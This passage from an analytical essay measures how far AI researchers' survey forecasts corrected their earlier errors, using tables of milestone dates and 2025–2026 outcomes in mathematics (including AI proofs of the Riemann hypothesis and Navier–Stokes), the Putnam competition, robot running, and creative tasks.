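If α is zero and there is no noise, the share corrected is 1/(1 + β), where β is the slope. In the example, the forecast moved two years earlier and needed to move another four, so β is 2 and the share is one third. For professional forecasts of US inflation, Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a slope of about 1.2, which means the average forecast moved a little under half as far as it should have.

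An average forecast can change too little even when each forecaster responds sensibly to the news. Each sees only some of the news, mixed with misleading signals, and so gives it only partial weight. Averaging many forecasts cancels out the misleading signals, but the average still gives the news too little weight. AI researchers could produce the same pattern if each knew their own field well and the others only from headlines.

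The test works best with a long series of forecasts and outcomes. The milestone surveys include only one revision for each of 32 tasks, and most of the outcomes are still unknown. A single cause, such as ChatGPT, can also affect many of the tasks at once.

Small samples also bias the slope. If the 2023 respondents to one question happen to be unusually optimistic, the revision looks larger and the task seems to arrive late compared with their forecast, so chance alone pushes the slope towards overcorrection. An unusual 2022 sample changes the size of the revision but not the remaining error, which pulls the slope towards zero.

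### The nine tasks already done

The next table uses October 2023, when the survey opened, as the outcome date for the nine tasks that AI could already do. The needed correction is an estimate based on the 2022 median answers, and the actual correction comes from the fixed-probabilities answers that Grace and colleagues compare.

| Task | Correction needed (years earlier) | Actual date shift (years) | Share corrected |
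|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code | 1.8 | 1.3 earlier | 72% |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | 8.8 | 3.8 earlier | 43% |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 3.8 | 1.1 earlier | 29% |
| Answer factoid questions | 3.3 | 0.4 earlier | 12% |
| Explain a machine's moves to a layman | 7.8 | 0.6 earlier | 8% |
| Write a good history essay | 1.8 | None | 0% |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.8 | 0.2 later | −5% |
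| Learn to sort very long lists | 3.8 | 0.3 later | −8% |
| Sort images of unfamiliar objects | 1.8 | 1.0 later | −56% |

Together, the nine dates needed to move about 37 years earlier but moved less than six, or 16% of the way. The shares are approximate because the two columns summarise the answers differently. But none of the dates came close to being overcorrected, and three moved in the wrong direction.

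The slope of the economists' regression is almost no help in deciding whether the forecasts corrected too little or too much. It is about 0.2 across the nine tasks, which would suggest a slight undercorrection, but −0.5 without the questions that have no settled answer, which would suggest overcorrection. The regression's constant, α, does show that the typical forecast was still more than three years too late, whether or not it had just changed.

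A strict reading of the task descriptions would raise the shares for some of these tasks, but not for poker.

### Three years later

The next table covers ten tasks from different fields. The shifts come from the fixed-probabilities answers, while the 2023 dates come from everyone's answers, so adding a shift to a 2023 date gives only an approximate 2022 date.

| Task | Date shift, 2022 to 2023 (years) | 2023 forecast | Position in December 2026 |
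|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code | 1.3 earlier | 2025 | Done before the survey |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 1.7 earlier | 2030 to 2033 | Done by November 2025 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 1.3 later | 2045 | Largely done, but AI may not choose the theorems |
| Win a 5 km city race on two legs | 2.3 earlier | 2030 to 2033 | A robot has run fast enough, over a longer distance |
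| Write a bestseller | 4.9 earlier | About 2030 | Too early to show overcorrection |
| Write a Top 40 song | 1.4 earlier | 2028 to 2030 | Too early to show overcorrection |
| Beat the best Go players after human-sized practice | 0.4 earlier | 2030 to 2033 | Too early to show overcorrection |
| Fold laundry | 0.5 later | 2028 to 2030 | Forecast date still ahead |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 1.6 later | 2028 to 2030 | Forecast date still ahead |
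| Assemble any LEGO set | 1.6 later | 2030 to 2033 | Forecast date still ahead |

### Famous unsolved problems

Mathematics is the clearest case, because researchers expected it to take the longest. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem within 27 years, or by 2050. The question was new, so we can't calculate how much of an earlier error they corrected, but we can compare the forecast with what happened.

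OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes what followed. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. In October, it released hundreds of results at once. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed.

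The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later, after four checks:

- The statement at issue really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, where experts had examined it.
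- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- Alpöge's theorem is exactly the statement in Mathlib, according to two independent comparison tools.
- The proof is valid, according to Lean's own checker and several others written in different programming languages.

These checks can establish whether the theorem is true, but not whether AI met the survey's milestone. To meet it, a system must be given a list of long-standing unsolved problems and solve one "without more input from humans".

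### How much the humans contributed

The Riemann proof probably fails that condition. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from the announcement, in which Alpöge describes a collaboration. He had the two of them work on combining two very different ideas that had already met in a simpler "toy" setting, then guided the work to a part of number theory that resembled that setting.

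He says that from there Claude did the more remarkable work and "far outpaced me near the finish line". He says there were tens of such moments and gives one example. The proof chains together many copies of a construction called a theta lift, and Claude proposed how long the chain should be.

Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, this proof seems to have needed its human guide's expertise, unlike other recent AI results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises an earlier entry in that column, which contrasts the months Alpöge spent working repeatedly with Claude and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

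A single prompt is close to what the survey describes, since the system has to receive the problem somehow. The best candidates for the milestone are therefore OpenAI's results:

| Result | Announced in 2026 | Evidence on human input |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | May | A leading mathematician would credit no human with the solution |
| Navier–Stokes problem | September | OpenAI names no human authors |
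| Hundreds of October results | October | Most came from a single prompt |
| Riemann hypothesis | November | An expert chose the approach and guided the work |

The mathematician in the first row is Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist. Quanta Magazine quotes him as saying that the model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" but that no human should be credited with the solution itself. Using published mathematics shouldn't count against the model here, because human mathematicians do the same and the survey rules out only further input.

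The evidence in the second row is weak. OpenAI has named no human authors on the results it has posted since May, but people may still have helped. When the magazine asked about one such paper, a spokesperson said it was "the result of work from everyone at OpenAI."

The written Navier–Stokes argument is also disputed. Torres says that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written proof. That matters to anyone trying to learn from the written version, but it has much less bearing on whether AI can solve such problems.

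The survey also gives the Millennium Prize problems only as examples, so other problems can count. The unit distance conjecture, which had been open for 80 years, arguably does. If so, AI reached the milestone in May 2026, 24 years before the forecast date. A stricter judge could say that nobody has yet documented a fully unaided AI solution to a problem as famous as the Riemann hypothesis. Even if that took another ten years, the 2023 forecast would still be about 14 years too late.

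How much the result should have surprised the 2023 respondents depends on how they spread the chance of success over time. If the chance was the same every year, a 50% chance within 27 years implies about an 8% chance by November 2026. A constant yearly chance seems a reasonable guess for the group's forecast, because their forecast for HLMI, 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, closely fits that pattern. If the problem instead needed four breakthroughs in a row, the chance by November 2026 would have been only about 0.1%. A forecaster could miss an 8% event through bad luck, but a 0.1% event would mean that the forecast was badly wrong.

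### Publishable theorems

Unlike the question about famous problems, the one about theorems has an earlier forecast to compare with. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for theorems moved about a year later, to 2045. If AI can do this task before about 2044, researchers moved the date in the wrong direction.

To meet the survey's conditions, AI must routinely and autonomously prove theorems that are good enough for top journals, and come up with the theorems itself.

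The quality is no longer in doubt. Besides the Riemann proof, AI has proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement about the same function. Quanta Magazine reports in *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that human experts have worked through that proof and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

OpenAI's October release is good evidence that AI now routinely proves new theorems. Williams counts 706 significant results in it, while Torres gives 377. Either number is far more than almost any mathematician publishes in a lifetime, though not every result would suit a top journal. If most of them came from a single prompt, the work was also largely autonomous.

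The last condition is the hardest to judge. Finding a question that is new, interesting and within reach is a different skill from answering one. People posed the unit distance, Navier–Stokes and Riemann problems long before AI solved them, so the solutions don't show whether AI has that skill. A strict judge could therefore say that AI has not yet done the task.

This may also explain why AI seems to have reached the two mathematics milestones in the reverse of the order researchers expected. They expected AI to prove publishable theorems five years before it solved a famous open problem, presumably because a typical journal theorem is much easier to prove. But only the task about famous problems gives AI the questions to work on.

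The doubt over this condition hardly changes the assessment of the forecast. Even if AI needs until 2030 to choose its own theorems well, the 2045 date will still be 15 years too late. Sampling error is also too small to explain the shortfall. At the most optimistic end of the margin of error, the date moved about six years earlier between the two surveys, only a third of the correction needed for an outcome in 2026.

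### The Putnam competition

Respondents moved the Putnam forecast in the right direction, by about 1.7 years. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 competition, in which the best human entrant scored 90.

The model used a lot of computing power and did not sit the exam under the same conditions as the students. But the survey question requires only that AI "perform as well as the best human entrants" and sets no limit on computing power. On that reading, researchers corrected roughly 20% to 30% of their error, and their 2023 forecast was still at least four years too late.

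The error was probably larger, because a task can count as feasible up to a year before a lab does it. AI may therefore have reached this milestone by late 2024.

### Robots and games

If researchers overreacted to ChatGPT, the clearest signs should be in the fields where language models helped least, such as robotics and games. Researchers would have moved their forecasts in those fields earlier, and the predicted dates would then pass without the milestones being met.

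Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast dates for folding laundry, assembling LEGO, and playing StarCraft, Angry Birds and the full set of Atari games all moved later, so respondents can't have become too optimistic about these tasks in that period. If the tasks take even longer than the 2023 forecasts, respondents will have moved the dates in the right direction but not far enough.

The 5 km race is the main exception, because its forecast date moved 2.3 years earlier. That change seemed likely to be an overcorrection, since running robots had made only modest progress by 2023. Progress then sped up. In April 2025, the winning robot in a Beijing half-marathon took 2 hours and 40 minutes. A year later, a robot built by the phone maker Honor won the same event in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, about seven minutes faster than the human world record.

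A robot that can hold that average speed for 21 km should be able to hold it for 5 km, which would take just under 12 minutes. The men's road record is 12 minutes and 49 seconds. However, the milestone calls for beating the fastest runners in a 5 km race through city streets, and the robots in Beijing ran on a separate track from the human runners. If the result counts, even this forecast moved only about a third of the way to the right date.

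The laundry and LEGO milestones need to be judged more carefully, because impressive demonstrations can fall well short of the survey's descriptions. A robot has to fold laundry as neatly and as fast as the median shop employee, so a video of one slowly folding towels doesn't qualify. For LEGO, it has to assemble any set using hardware that wasn't designed for the job. The 2023 respondents forecast dates between 2028 and 2033 for these milestones, so a lack of success won't count against their forecasts for some years.

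Angry Birds will probably be the first game to reach its forecast date, which was the third-earliest of all 39 tasks in the 2023 survey. Few labs have any reason to attempt Angry Birds or StarCraft, so if either date passes without a successful system, we won't know whether the forecast was too optimistic or the task was neglected.

### Writing and music

Writing a bestseller is where an overcorrection is most likely to appear. Its date moved further than any other task's, from 2036 or later to about 2030, so there is a window of at least six years in which the verdict would be "too much". Taking 2036 as the old date, the possible outcomes are:

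| AI can write a bestseller in | Share corrected | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 67% | Too little |
| 2030 | 100% | Exactly right |
| 2033 | 200% | Too much |
| 2040 | −150% | Wrong direction |

It may be hard to agree on which row applies, because the novel or story only has to be good enough for the bestseller list and doesn't need to appear on it. Sales depend partly on the author's name, the publisher's marketing and luck, so a good AI novel could still sell badly. Readers might also avoid a book because a machine wrote it, whatever its quality.

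The Top 40 task has the same difficulty. A song must be good enough to reach the chart, and the system must produce the complete audio file. An AI song that charts would be strong evidence that AI can do the task, but only if people hadn't rewritten the lyrics or recorded the vocals. The absence of such a song would be weak evidence that AI can't produce one.

The fake-song task is easier to test, because it depends on listeners instead of sales. Researchers could play experienced listeners a new song by an artist and an AI imitation, and see whether they can tell the two apart. It would not be enough to show that most people can't distinguish AI music from human music in general, since imitating a particular singer whom fans know well is harder.

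### Other forecasters

Like the AI researchers, the leading mathematician Terence Tao expected mathematics to take longer. According to Williams, he had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, the same year the survey's respondents gave for a famous open problem. However, Tao was talking about one particular problem and allowed for human help.

Specialist forecasters were also surprised. Williams reports that superforecasters, who are chosen for their record of accurate predictions, gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, also gave low odds of a solution to the Riemann hypothesis.

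On the forecasting site Metaculus, the date for the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s as recently as July 2026. Mowshowitz points out that it had moved to about 2035 just before the announcement. Depending on where in the 2040s it started, the forecasters had corrected about 40% to 65% of their error. That is better than the AI researchers did on theorems in 2023, but the Metaculus forecasters had much more evidence, including the Navier–Stokes solution and OpenAI's October results.

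Mowshowitz warns that many people on Metaculus don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the site's date probably lagged behind what its users believed. The 2023 survey doesn't have this problem, because everyone gave a fresh answer. Its respondents still predicted that tasks AI had already done were years away, so old answers can't be the only reason that forecasts move too slowly.

The Riemann proof may also have caused an overcorrection. Within about a week, one prediction market's odds that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP, another Millennium Prize problem, is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz thinks the old odds were too low but the jump was an overreaction.
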